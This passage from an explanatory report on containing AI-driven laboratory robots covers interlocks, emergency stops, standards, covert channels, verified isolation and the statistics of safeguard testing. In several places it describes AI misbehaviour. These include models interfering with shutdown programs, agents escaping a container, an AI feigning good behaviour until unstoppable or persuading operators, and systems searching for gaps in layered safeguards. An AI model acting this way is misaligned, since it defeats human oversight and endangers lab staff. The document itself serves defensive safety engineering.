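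The filter's inputs need protection as well as its code. KNOWS lets the gripper touch whichever object π0.5 indicates it is reaching for, so if the model reaches for the wrong flask, the filter may allow the contact. A distance sensor wired directly to the filter avoids this dependence on the model, though it cannot identify what is in the flask. Qin and colleagues allow looser force limits in simulation than on a real robot, so the agent must also be unable to choose which limits apply.

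The laboratory could mount the filter's computer on the robot, next to the motor controller, and connect the laser scanner to it by cable. The planner would send its requests by Wi-Fi. If the filter stopped responding, certified stopping hardware would have to take over. To change a limit, a technician would have to plug a cable into the robot, so neither the planner nor anyone using a stolen password could raise the speed cap remotely. The technician would also have to do this whenever the laboratory moved a bench, which would be inconvenient.

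## Physical limits, interlocks and emergency stops

A command filter is a program, so a crash, a faulty sensor or a wrong setting can make it useless. Some physical limits hold whatever the software commands. An arm whose motors can lift only two kilograms will not lift ten, and a locked steel door keeps the robot out of the solvent store even if every computer fails.

### Weak motors, end stops and small supplies

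A machine's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Suppose the laboratory robot weighs 150 kg. It has 75 joules at 1 m/s and less than 5 at 0.25 m/s. If its gears limit it to the lower speed, no command from the planner can make it hit someone harder than that on a level floor. The motors also have to be weak, because a slow robot that keeps pushing can still crush a person against a wall.

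A mechanical end stop is a solid block that a moving part hits at the end of its permitted range. One bolted to the base of a robot arm can keep the arm from swinging out over the aisle. ISO 10218 (revised in February 2025), the main international standard for industrial robots, covers mechanical stops as well as electrical and software limits on motion (International Organization for Standardization, 2025). A software limit is easier to adjust when the laboratory moves a bench, because moving an end stop takes a spanner. That also makes the end stop hard to move for an AI system that has only a network connection.

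The laboratory can also limit the energy and materials within the system's reach. Like a cap on speed, this limit works whatever the cause of the danger. A 200-watt heater needs about 28 minutes to bring a litre of water from room temperature to boiling, ignoring heat losses, while a 2,000-watt heater needs less than three. The weaker heater gives people time to notice a wrong setting. A robot that can reach only 50 millilitres of acid can spill no more than that.

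Weak motors do not make every job safe, because even a weak push can tip over a beaker. The tool matters too. A push of 50 newtons through a needle tip of one square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure of the same push through a pad of ten square centimetres. ISO 10218 therefore no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and applies the word "collaborative" only to a whole application, including its tool, task and room.

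### Fences, interlocks and stop circuits

Where the robot has to be strong or fast, a fence can keep people away from it. People still need to get in to refill racks and clear up spills, so the fence has a door, and an interlock cuts power to the motors when someone opens it. Usually the motors can run only while a small current flows through the door switch, so a broken wire stops them just as an open door does. Emergency stop buttons normally work on the same principle, and so do the arm's brakes in many cases, with springs that clamp the joints whenever the power fails. A separately wired circuit of this kind works without a command from the AI system and can't be overridden by one.

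ISO 10218 distinguishes three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, a safeguard such as a door switch triggers a protective stop, and a normal stop ends ordinary work. The planner may need the normal stop several times an hour, for example to wait for a rack, but it should not be involved in the other two.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because the person who opened the door may still be inside when a colleague closes it. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, was last revised in 2023. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers' association DGUV, says the control system has to detect a change in the signal from the reset button, so a taped-down button does not count as a reset. Remote access must also be limited by default so that it cannot endanger an unnoticed person in the danger zone.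 On the laboratory robot, this is a good reason to let the planner request a restart but leave the reset to someone who can see the whole enclosure.

An interlock can also fail because staff dislike it and bypass it. If opening the door ruins a six-hour experiment, a technician will be tempted to hold the switch closed with a magnet or tape. The 2023 edition requires designers to minimise any motive for defeating a safety function and to consider how people will actually use the machine. Babcock and colleagues similarly warned that people may be tempted to bypass software containers that are too awkward to work with.

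### How far away a person has to be

A robot without a fence needs a scanner that detects people early enough for it to stop. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines the protective separation distance as the minimum distance that allows the robot to stop before it collides with someone. Both parties keep moving during that time, so the distance is a sum:

S = v<sub>h</sub>(t<sub>r</sub> + t<sub>b</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>r</sub> + ½v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>b</sub> + C + Z

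Here v<sub>h</sub> and v<sub>r</sub> are the speeds at which the person and the robot move towards each other, t<sub>r</sub> is the time the system takes to react, and t<sub>b</sub> is the braking time. C allows for an outstretched arm that the scanner has not yet detected, and Z allows for errors in measuring positions. The factor ½ applies if the robot slows at a constant rate, because its average speed while braking is then half its initial speed.

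Suppose a person walks towards the laboratory robot at 1.6 m/s while it approaches them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
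| Allowance for reach | | 0.20 |
| Allowance for measurement error | | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot has a limited effect. At 0.25 m/s, with equally strong brakes, the robot would still need 0.61 m. In a narrow laboratory aisle, it would have to stop almost every time somebody walked past.

The reaction time matters a great deal because the robot and the person both keep moving at full speed during it. If the stop depended on a model that received new images every 0.5 seconds, a reaction time of that length would raise the distance to 2.23 m. With a planner that took 7.7 seconds, as GPT-6 Astra did in the navigation test, the distance would be about 21 m, longer than many laboratories. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) accordingly assigns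 the monitoring to external observer systems in the robot's work area.

Designers conventionally assume a speed of 1.6 m/s when they cannot measure how fast a person is moving, and 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*). In the example, someone running at 3 m/s would need a separation of 1.75 m, so a scanner set to 1.19 m would trigger the stop too late.

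Bricher and Müller tried to recover some of the time lost to cautious safety distances. Ordinary laser scanners cannot tell a person from a trolley, so they used a depth camera and neural networks to detect people, and in some versions individual body parts, near a KUKA arm that was driving screws. When someone came close, the arm slowed to a speed at which a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits for the human body. The task took up to 15% less time than with conventional safety equipment. They call this a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. They measured each network's delays for only 300 seconds, whereas the safety standards require the worst-case delay, including hardware faults.

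Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains that monitoring based on the distance formula treats a moving robot as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. That works for an empty gripper. But if the robot stops abruptly while holding an open beaker of acid, the acid may splash onto someone even if the beaker stops at a safe distance.

### One dangerous failure in a million hours

A door switch can stick and a relay can weld shut. ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function, such as "opening the door stops the arm", by how often it fails dangerously, meaning it would not work when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from a, the least reliable, to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range for level d as at least one dangerous failure per ten million hours but fewer than one per million.

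For a single robot that runs 8,000 hours a year, this limit corresponds to one failure in 125 years. A company with 1,000 such robots should therefore expect up to 8 failures a year, or up to 40 failures a year if each robot relies on five separate safety functions at level d. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a broken door switch, for example, does harm only if someone opens the door before anyone discovers the fault.

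Frequent self-tests therefore make a large difference. In one common design, separate equipment tests a single working channel. ISO 13849-1 requires it to run tests at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, unless the test happens at the moment of need and still prevents the harm. If staff open the door ten times a day, the equipment has to test the circuit at least 1,000 times a day.

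Industrial robots have long had a usual minimum of level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with the automation supplier's specialists a year before the revised standard came out, reported that the revision would also accept simpler designs with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 in ten million hours. For the fleet of 1,000, that is at most about 3.5 dangerous failures a year. The revised standard also has a separate class for very weak robots that pose little danger. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, their controls usually need only level b, which allows up to ten times as many failures as level d.

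These rates cover random faults, such as a relay wearing out, but not deliberate attempts to bypass a safeguard. A trick that bypasses the relay on one robot will probably work on all 1,000.

DGUV points out that ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security, although security problems can affect safety functions. The published edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, dates from 2010. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) lists a third edition whose final vote closes on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Even the new edition requires engineers to consider malevolent action only when they analyse hazards and risks, and refers them to other standards for how to defend against it. ISO 10218 goes somewhat further and now includes cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot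 safety.

In 2017, attackers used the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to install malicious software, now known as Triton, on the plant's safety controllers. The software was discovered after the controllers shut the plant down. A high performance level would not have kept the attackers out. The laboratory can avoid this problem for its simplest safety functions by using a switch, a relay and a cable, none of which has a network address.

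These standards offer little help to engineers who want to put a learned model inside a safety function, as Bricher and Müller did experimentally. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The new edition of IEC 61508 clarifies how AI fits into its scope, but limits the related requirements to the hazard analysis and refers to outside guidance. A separate ISO/IEC specification on functional safety and AI systems is still a draft. For now, it is easier to show that a door switch meets level d than that a neural network will recognise a crouching technician equally reliably.

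### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated cancer patients in the 1980s. It could deliver a weak electron beam directly to the patient. It could also produce X-rays using a beam about a hundred times as strong, with a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. Without those parts in place, the strong beam could kill the patient.

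Earlier machines in the series had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check that everything was in position. Software errors allowed the beam to fire when the settings did not match the equipment. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died.

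Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, the computer scientists who published the best-known investigation of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993, reported that the older Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors. The Therac-20's interlocks kept the error from injuring patients, as it later did on the Therac-25, and it blew fuses instead. The blown fuses were a nuisance to hospitals, and nobody connected them with a potentially fatal fault.

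An owner of AI-driven robots could make the same mistake. A robot that has worked behind a fence for two years without hurting anyone may still be dangerous without the fence, because its accident record only shows that the two are safe together. A more useful record to have before deciding whether to remove the fence would list each time the interlock cut the power and what the planner was attempting.

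### Davis's hidden cut-off device

To stop a robot that tries to stay switched on, Davis proposes that its builders hide a device inside it, out of its reach. On receiving a particular signal, the device would cut off the power or, for more dramatic effect, set off a small grenade. Davis considers this very easy because people build the robots. He thinks the robot probably could not find out how the device worked and certainly could not prevent it from working.

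The first half of this proposal is sound engineering, but a laboratory full of solvents should not use the grenade. A separate cut-off protects against software that interferes with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with a shutdown program to finish their tasks. A model that can only edit files cannot disable a relay in the power cable.

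Secrecy is less useful. A hidden device that nobody tests may have failed years ago, and technicians who repair the robot need to know where the device is. Relying on a stop signal is also a weakness, because the signal may not reach a robot that is behind a thick wall or out of radio range. Engineers can instead let the robot run only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, so that losing that signal stops it. The drawback is that every lapse in the Wi-Fi leaves the robot standing in an aisle.

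The main reply to Davis is that a capable system does not have to defeat the cut-off, or even know where it is, if it can avoid giving anyone a reason to use it. In *Superintelligence*, the book Davis was reviewing, Bostrom describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns against people only when they can no longer stop it. A system could also make itself so useful that switching it off would be expensive, or give a harmless explanation for whatever alarmed the staff.

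People may hesitate even without such persuasion. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. An emergency stop button would not have helped, because nobody wanted to press it. Automatic triggers help because they do not depend on anyone's suspicions. For example, a protective stop can act when someone comes within 1.19 m. However, automatic triggers can respond only to conditions that engineers have thought to measure.

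The cut-off may also be in the wrong place. If the AI model runs on a separate server, cutting the robot's power stops the arm but leaves the model running. That is enough for an accident, but if the model is working against its operators and can reach other equipment, they need a second cut-off for the server. Davis also acknowledges that a foolish or malicious person might build a machine that controls its own off switch.

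### When stopping does harm

Cutting the power is a good emergency measure only if the machine is safe without it.

| Machine | What may happen if the power is cut | Safer response | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a level floor | It brakes and stands still | The same | Spring-applied brakes |
| Arm holding a hot flask | The gripper opens and drops the flask | Keep hold of it, then set it down | The grip, then the arm's motors |
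| Drone in flight | It falls | Land at once in a clear place | Battery, rotors, sensors and flight controller |
| Reactor in which the reaction gives off heat | Stirring and cooling stop, but the reaction continues | Stop adding reagents and keep cooling | Coolant supply, stirrer and valves |

A drone that loses power 50 m up hits the ground after about three seconds at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Its flight controller could use a small reserve of energy to land, but if the operators suspect that the controller is causing the danger, they have to choose between an uncontrolled fall and a landing by software they no longer trust. A parachute with its own release avoids that choice, but it adds weight and needs enough height to open.

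Chemists often control a heat-producing reaction by adding one ingredient slowly. If a power cut stops the cooling while unreacted material is still in the reactor, the mixture heats up, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. Engineers can fit one valve that springs shut to cut off the ingredient and another that springs open to let in cooling water, both without electricity or a command. But the mixture may still need stirring, in which case the stirrer needs a backup power supply that the emergency stop does not disconnect.

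ISO 13849-1 requires designers to specify, for each safety function, what triggers it, how and how quickly the machine reaches its safe state, what happens if the energy supply fails, and which function has priority when two conflict. For example, the interlock on the solvent store's door could stop the robot halfway through the doorway, where it would hold the fire door open.

Some devices have no power-off state that is safe in every situation. A gripper that springs closed will keep hold of a flask when the power fails, but also of a trapped finger. ISO 10218 includes requirements for moving a robot without drive power, which matter here because someone has to be able to free the finger.

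Where stopping is dangerous, anyone or anything that can trigger a stop can do harm. An AI system with no control over a reactor's valves could still do damage if it could trigger the reactor's emergency stop at the worst moment. A person could also do damage by deliberately stepping in front of a scanner to trigger a stop. A process that is not always safe to stop therefore needs a shutdown sequence that remains safe whoever starts it. The sequence needs working valves, power and usually some software, so reaching a safe state depends on more equipment than simply cutting the power would.

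### Robots that work among people

A fence cannot separate people from a robot built to work among them. ISO 10218 does not solve this problem, because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. It also does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, according to an ISO proposal for a new standard. ISO's separate working draft for industrial mobile robots that travel on the ground would fit the laboratory's wheeled robot better.

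An emergency stop can create a new hazard with a humanoid, because a standing humanoid that loses power may fall over. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, compared with 30 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 1 m/s. It can fall in any direction and hit anyone within its own height. The formula that gave 1.19 m has no term for a fall, because it is based on the assumption that the robot is harmless once it has braked.

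To stay upright, the robot may need the same software that the emergency stop was meant to overrule. In Figure's Helix 02, a neural network maintains the robot's balance. An emergency stop that bypassed this network would need another way to lower the robot to the floor, such as a simple, separately tested controller or joints that give way slowly. A robot with three or four wheels on a low base avoids this problem and can carry vials across a flat floor nearly as well.

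ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that actively balance themselves, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled ones. The standard had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Companies are already putting such robots into factories, so some will be several years old before the standard exists.

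The draft would also leave out much of what the laboratory needs. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not homes or hospitals. It does not cover corrosive or potentially explosive surroundings, or inherently dangerous loads such as acids and bases. A humanoid carrying acid past a solvent store would pose several hazards that the draft does not cover, even if the robot complied with every clause. A separate second part is planned on how to integrate these robots into a workplace.

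Fences can still help if the laboratory puts them around the hazards instead of around the robot. A locked cabinet keeps the robot away from concentrated acid, a fixed screen keeps it away from the burner, and a hatch lets it deliver a vial to an enclosed instrument without reaching inside. The laboratory can also keep people and the robot apart by having it move heavy or dangerous loads only at night, behind interlocked doors. During the day the robot would carry small, sealed vials at 0.25 m/s, and researchers would have to fetch more dangerous loads, such as a litre of acid, themselves.

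## What can be proved and measured about containment

A laboratory that has installed a sandbox, a command filter and a locked acid cabinet still has to decide how much to trust them. It can use mathematics to answer a few questions about containment for every program an AI system might run. For most others, it has to count failures in trials, and a record with no failures usually supports a much weaker claim than it seems to.

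### No program can check every program for harm

In the best-known mathematical result, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The argument is a proof by contradiction that starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

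1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It always finishes, and it answers "yes" exactly when running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T only calculates, so it harms nobody by itself. The new program therefore does harm if T halts, and otherwise does none.
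4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer also reveals whether T halts.
5. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's result. The perfect checker cannot exist.

A program for the laboratory robot could test the even numbers from 4 upwards until it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and then make the robot drop a bottle of acid. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. A perfect checker would have to work out whether one exists to determine whether the robot was safe.

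Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from checking to containment by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They also assume that one of its available operations harms people. Under these assumptions, predicting whether the superintelligence will do harm is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will. The title of the Max Planck Society's press summary, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond this result, because people can control many things whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

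### What the proof leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to check.

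An example from the original paper supports both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody knew whether some 40 machines with only five states would ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, although no general method exists. But the record six-state machine that the paper mentions runs for more than 10<sup>36534</sup> steps, and any useful AI system is far more complicated.

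CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This was more plausible in 2021, before AI agents routinely wrote and ran their own code. A robot's planner may now write and run code to control the robot's movements. The laboratory could restrict the planner to a fixed list of skills, but would lose some of the flexibility it bought the planner for.

The theorem also does not apply to a checker that refuses whatever it cannot verify. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking harmful actions and allowing all others, and their theorem rules out only a checker that does both perfectly. A cautious checker would refuse the program with the acid bottle, perhaps wrongly, and would also refuse some safe AI systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any fixed set of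 formal rules rich enough to describe such a system leaves some true statements about its safety unprovable. A laboratory could accept these refusals as long as the checker can verify the programs the laboratory needs.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checking is possible with a small error rate. They doubt that formal verification, which proves properties of restricted kinds of program, could cope with a superintelligence that takes in the whole state of the world. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can check arbitrary models. They conclude that designers should build guarantees into the AI's architecture, including one that the AI always reaches a final state in a finite number of steps. A timer could end each of the robot's movements after 20 seconds, but the robot might already have dropped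 the vial.

Physical limits, such as gears that cap the robot's speed, avoid the problem differently, because they don't require anyone to predict what the AI will do. In the proof's terms, such a limit is meant to remove harmful operations, though it rarely removes all of them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

An AI system can also do harm by passing on information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Ordinary access controls keep the program away from data the customer has not shared. He defines the confinement problem as stopping the program from leaking the data it has legitimately received. A laboratory has this problem if it rents a planner from an AI company and lets it read unpublished recipes. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak may leave no evidence.

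Lampson describes three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other stored data that an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill that the program's owner receives, are meant to carry some information out, but a program may hide more in them. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, were not built for communication. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption as another example and describe timing channels, in which the timing of events carries the information.

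A robot's visible movements are another possible covert channel. Its route, speed and pauses could carry a message to anyone watching through a window, even if the laboratory has disconnected every cable. This matters if a system is working against its operators and has an accomplice, who may be a person or another AI system. It hardly matters for accidents, since a covert channel needs a sender and usually someone who knows how to read it.

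The strictest rule Lampson considers is total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program. He rejects it as impractical because it would forbid even harmless-looking requests to the operating system. He proposes instead that the customer decide in advance what outsiders will be able to observe, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. The laboratory could apply the same idea by making its robot leave the rack at fixed times and follow fixed routes, regardless of the planner's output, but the robot would then spend much of the day waiting.

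Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry, which takes less work than closing them. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, copying a 10-gigabyte AI model would take about 2,500 years, but a 128-bit encryption key would leak in just over two minutes.

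### Is a leakproof system possible?

The philosopher David Chalmers considered running an AI in a simulated world from which nothing can leak, so that people could study it before giving it access to their own world. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation receives information from it, and an AI that affects nobody is useless. An AI that understood people well enough could also persuade them to let it out. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early systems, and almost certainly safer than giving those systems bodies.

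His argument shows that a useful AI cannot have zero effect, but Lampson had already offered a way to make the effect small by limiting how much information the AI can send out. Twenty yes-or-no answers can convey only about a million different messages, far fewer than a page of laboratory instructions can. This makes it harder to smuggle out a plan or a persuasive speech. But the answers can still be false, and a single false "yes" to "is this beaker safe to pour away?" could injure someone.

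Chalmers also saw that designers would have to stop information from leaking in. Some people think doing so would make boxing much easier than he suggests. An AI that has learned only abstract mathematics, and has no clock, network or source of random numbers, would have little information to work out who its operators are or how to persuade them. Supporters argue that this approach would barely reduce performance and would let researchers study powerful systems safely.

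The claim about performance is plausible for proving theorems but much less plausible for work that depends on facts about the world. An AI needs to know biology to help cure a disease, and how factories work to design a better chip. Even a set of mathematics problems contains some information about the people who chose them. A rival can also build an AI that has all the information and does more with it.

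The laboratory's planner is poorly suited to this approach because it is a general-purpose language model that learned from human writing, and its cameras show it the room and the people in it all day. Staff can still withhold particular facts, such as the network layout or the code for the solvent store, but not the sample records, which the planner needs to identify hazards.

### Software with a proof of isolation

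Formal verification has produced isolation software with much stronger guarantees than testing can give. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its mathematical specification requires. Later proofs showed that, in a suitable configuration, a program in one compartment cannot change another compartment's data without permission or read it through storage channels.

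An AI agent in such a compartment could not escape through a coding mistake in the verified part of the kernel, because that part has none. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof, and OpenAI's agents escaped a container through it in July 2026. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, security testers who already controlled one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break out of that compartment. This is encouraging evidence from a machine with actuators, but an AI system might search for flaws longer and more widely than a team of people.

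Each guarantee depends on assumptions that the proof itself does not check.

| What the proof assumes | What could go wrong in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| The processor works as its model describes | The processor has a design flaw, like those that researchers disclosed in 2018 under the names Spectre and Meltdown |
| The start-up code and other unverified parts are correct | The computer starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
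| Devices cannot write to memory without restriction | A camera card or network card bypasses the kernel |
| The permissions are the ones the laboratory wants | Staff give the planner's compartment access to the wrong controller |
| The specification covers everything that matters | Information leaks through timing, which the seL4 proofs of confidentiality leave out |

More careful programming would not remove the last of these problems. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of security software that is working properly. For example, a correctly written kernel that shares the processor fairly between two compartments may still reveal to one how busy the other is.

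Verified isolation would be most useful on the small computer that runs the robot's command filter. It could keep the filter's settings separate from the program that receives messages over Wi-Fi, and the code is short enough to inspect. The planner's neural network would remain unverified, and the laboratory would still rely on the filter to check the planner's commands.

### The number of clean trials

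Nobody has a proof that the gripper will hold a wet vial, so the laboratory has to test it. Suppose the robot completes n trials without dropping one. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. This upper bound is known as the rule of three. It also gives the figure of about 20% for the guardrail that correctly refused all 15 of Grover's hazardous instructions.

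| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at five minutes per trial, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 104 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 28.5 years |

If the robots drop one vial during testing, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. Even that rate may be too high, because if the laboratory's robots handle 10,000 vials a day, they could still drop about one a day.

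A hundred robots could finish three million trials in under four months, and a simulator could finish them faster, but a clean record in simulation would be evidence only about simulated vials. Repeating similar trials can also add little evidence. If staff run 300 trials on each of 100 rack arrangements, they have 30,000 trials. But if the result depends only on the arrangement, they have in effect tested 100 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.01%.

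The trials may also leave out the dangerous case. Singh and colleagues describe driving tests that vary the weather extensively but never combine a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. They argue that a test campaign with a stated list of covered events and a record of failures can be more informative than a larger one that reports only average success. The evaluator also has to detect failures when they occur. If the robot's evaluator misses half of the dropped vials, n trials with no recorded failures support a bound of only 6/n.

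### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards can be combined like the layers of a sandbox, which could greatly reduce the number of trials needed if their failures were independent. A guardrail model, a command filter and a protective stop that each fail in 1 dangerous situation out of 100 would then all fail together only once in a million. The laboratory could test each safeguard 300 times and, if it saw no failures, reach a conclusion from 900 trials that would otherwise take three million.

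The shortcut fails if the safeguards have a common weakness. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. The shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of situations, and the separate failures coincide in 0.009<sup>3</sup>, or less than one in a million. All three safeguards therefore fail together in about 1 in 1,000 situations.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
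|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a 10% share, a third safeguard makes almost no difference and a fourth makes none. The laboratory would gain much more by finding the common cause, which is often a sensor. If the command filter and the protective stop read the same laser scanner, a glass door may defeat both. Singh and colleagues warn that safeguards also remain linked if they share a clock or a command path. For example, a software stop that waits in the same blocked message queue as the movement commands is not an independent physical safeguard.

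Testing each safeguard separately does not reveal the fraction of failures they share, because 300 clean trials of the filter don't show what the stop would have done at the same moment. Staff can look for common causes by disabling one component at a time, such as the scanner, the Wi-Fi or the power supply, and seeing which safeguards stop working. This finds only the causes they think of, and they will probably miss some, so they should be suspicious of an estimate of one failure in a million unless somebody can explain why the safeguards have nothing in common.

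### When the system looks for the gap

Both calculations describe failures that occur by chance. They are much less informative about a system that searches for weaknesses, because it can choose the situations in which it acts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the AI containment papers with Babcock, argues that AI safety should be judged by the worst case, as in cryptography. In the worst case, a single gap is enough for containment to fail, even if ordinary use would rarely reveal it.

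Even random search finds rare gaps with enough attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 6,900 attempts. A group of 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in OpenAI's tests, would need about six attempts each. Agents that learned from their failures or from each other would probably need fewer.

Searching can also defeat independent layers. If three layers each let through 1 attempt in 100 and an agent has to pass all of them in one go, it needs about a million attempts on average. But if the agent can get through one layer and stay there while it works on the next, it needs only about 100 attempts at each, or 300 in total. The figure returns to a million if staff notice the failed attempts and restore every layer before the agent can try again, so quick detection can be worth far more than another layer.

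Trials without a failure are also weaker evidence when a system suspects it is being tested, because it may behave well in all 30,000 trials and then act differently in daily use. Staff can hire people or use other AI systems to attack the safeguards. If the attacks fail, the result shows how much effort those attackers made without success. It does not give a failure rate, and a more capable attacker might succeed in an afternoon.

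A proof that covers every possible command still applies when the AI system searches for a way past the command filter. The system can then succeed only where one of the proof's assumptions is false, so engineers can concentrate on protecting those assumptions, for instance by locking the cabinet that contains the filter and its sensor cable. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but accepts that people can verify a simple, unchanging program such as one that plays noughts and crosses. A command filter is much closer to that program than to the self-improving superintelligence he discusses.

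Yampolskiy also argues that partial safety does not exist where humanity's survival is at stake. That may be right for a system that needs to escape only once, but an all-or-nothing standard is a poor one for everyday laboratory accidents, where halving the number of acid spills is well worth doing.

### Six conditions for relying on a test

The June 2026 framework of Singh and colleagues helps determine which conclusions a test supports. They use "sandbox" more broadly than computer security does, to mean any controlled setting for testing an AI system, including simulators and supervised trials. A test shows that the system had a certain property in the situations staff tried. Concluding that it will also have that property in daily use depends on six kinds of assumption. Here are those assumptions for the laboratory's trials with water-filled vials.

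| Condition | Question for the laboratory | How the trials could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Do the trials reproduce the physical and timing effects that matter? | Concentrated sulphuric acid is about 1.8 times as heavy as water, so a grip that holds a vial of water may slip |
| Coverage | Which situations did staff try? | Nobody tried a crouching person and a slow Wi-Fi link together |
| Observability | Would the records reveal a failure? | No sensor measures the force of the grip, so a cracked vial counts as a success |
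| Containment | How much harm could the trials themselves do? | The test robot can still send commands to working instruments |
| Transfer | Why should the results apply to daily work? | The trials took place at night in an empty room |
| Governance | Who reviews the evidence, and how does it affect the decision? | The manager who approves the robot sees only its success rate |

To turn such evidence into a decision, Singh and colleagues grade 15 more detailed aspects of a test as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The conclusion can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the aspects it depends on. In one worked example, a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model does well in a simulated test. The test gets strong grades for its complete records and large number of runs. But nobody has validated the contact forces or the delays, or tested deliberate attacks, so the evidence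 that the arm is safe beside people is weak, and more simulated runs would not strengthen it.

The rule is useful because it directs effort to the missing evidence. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are their own judgements, that the rule gives no probability of an accident, and that strong grades throughout would not prove that the robot is safe. The rule also gives the same result for one weak aspect as for ten, though a laboratory choosing between two robots would want to tell these cases apart.

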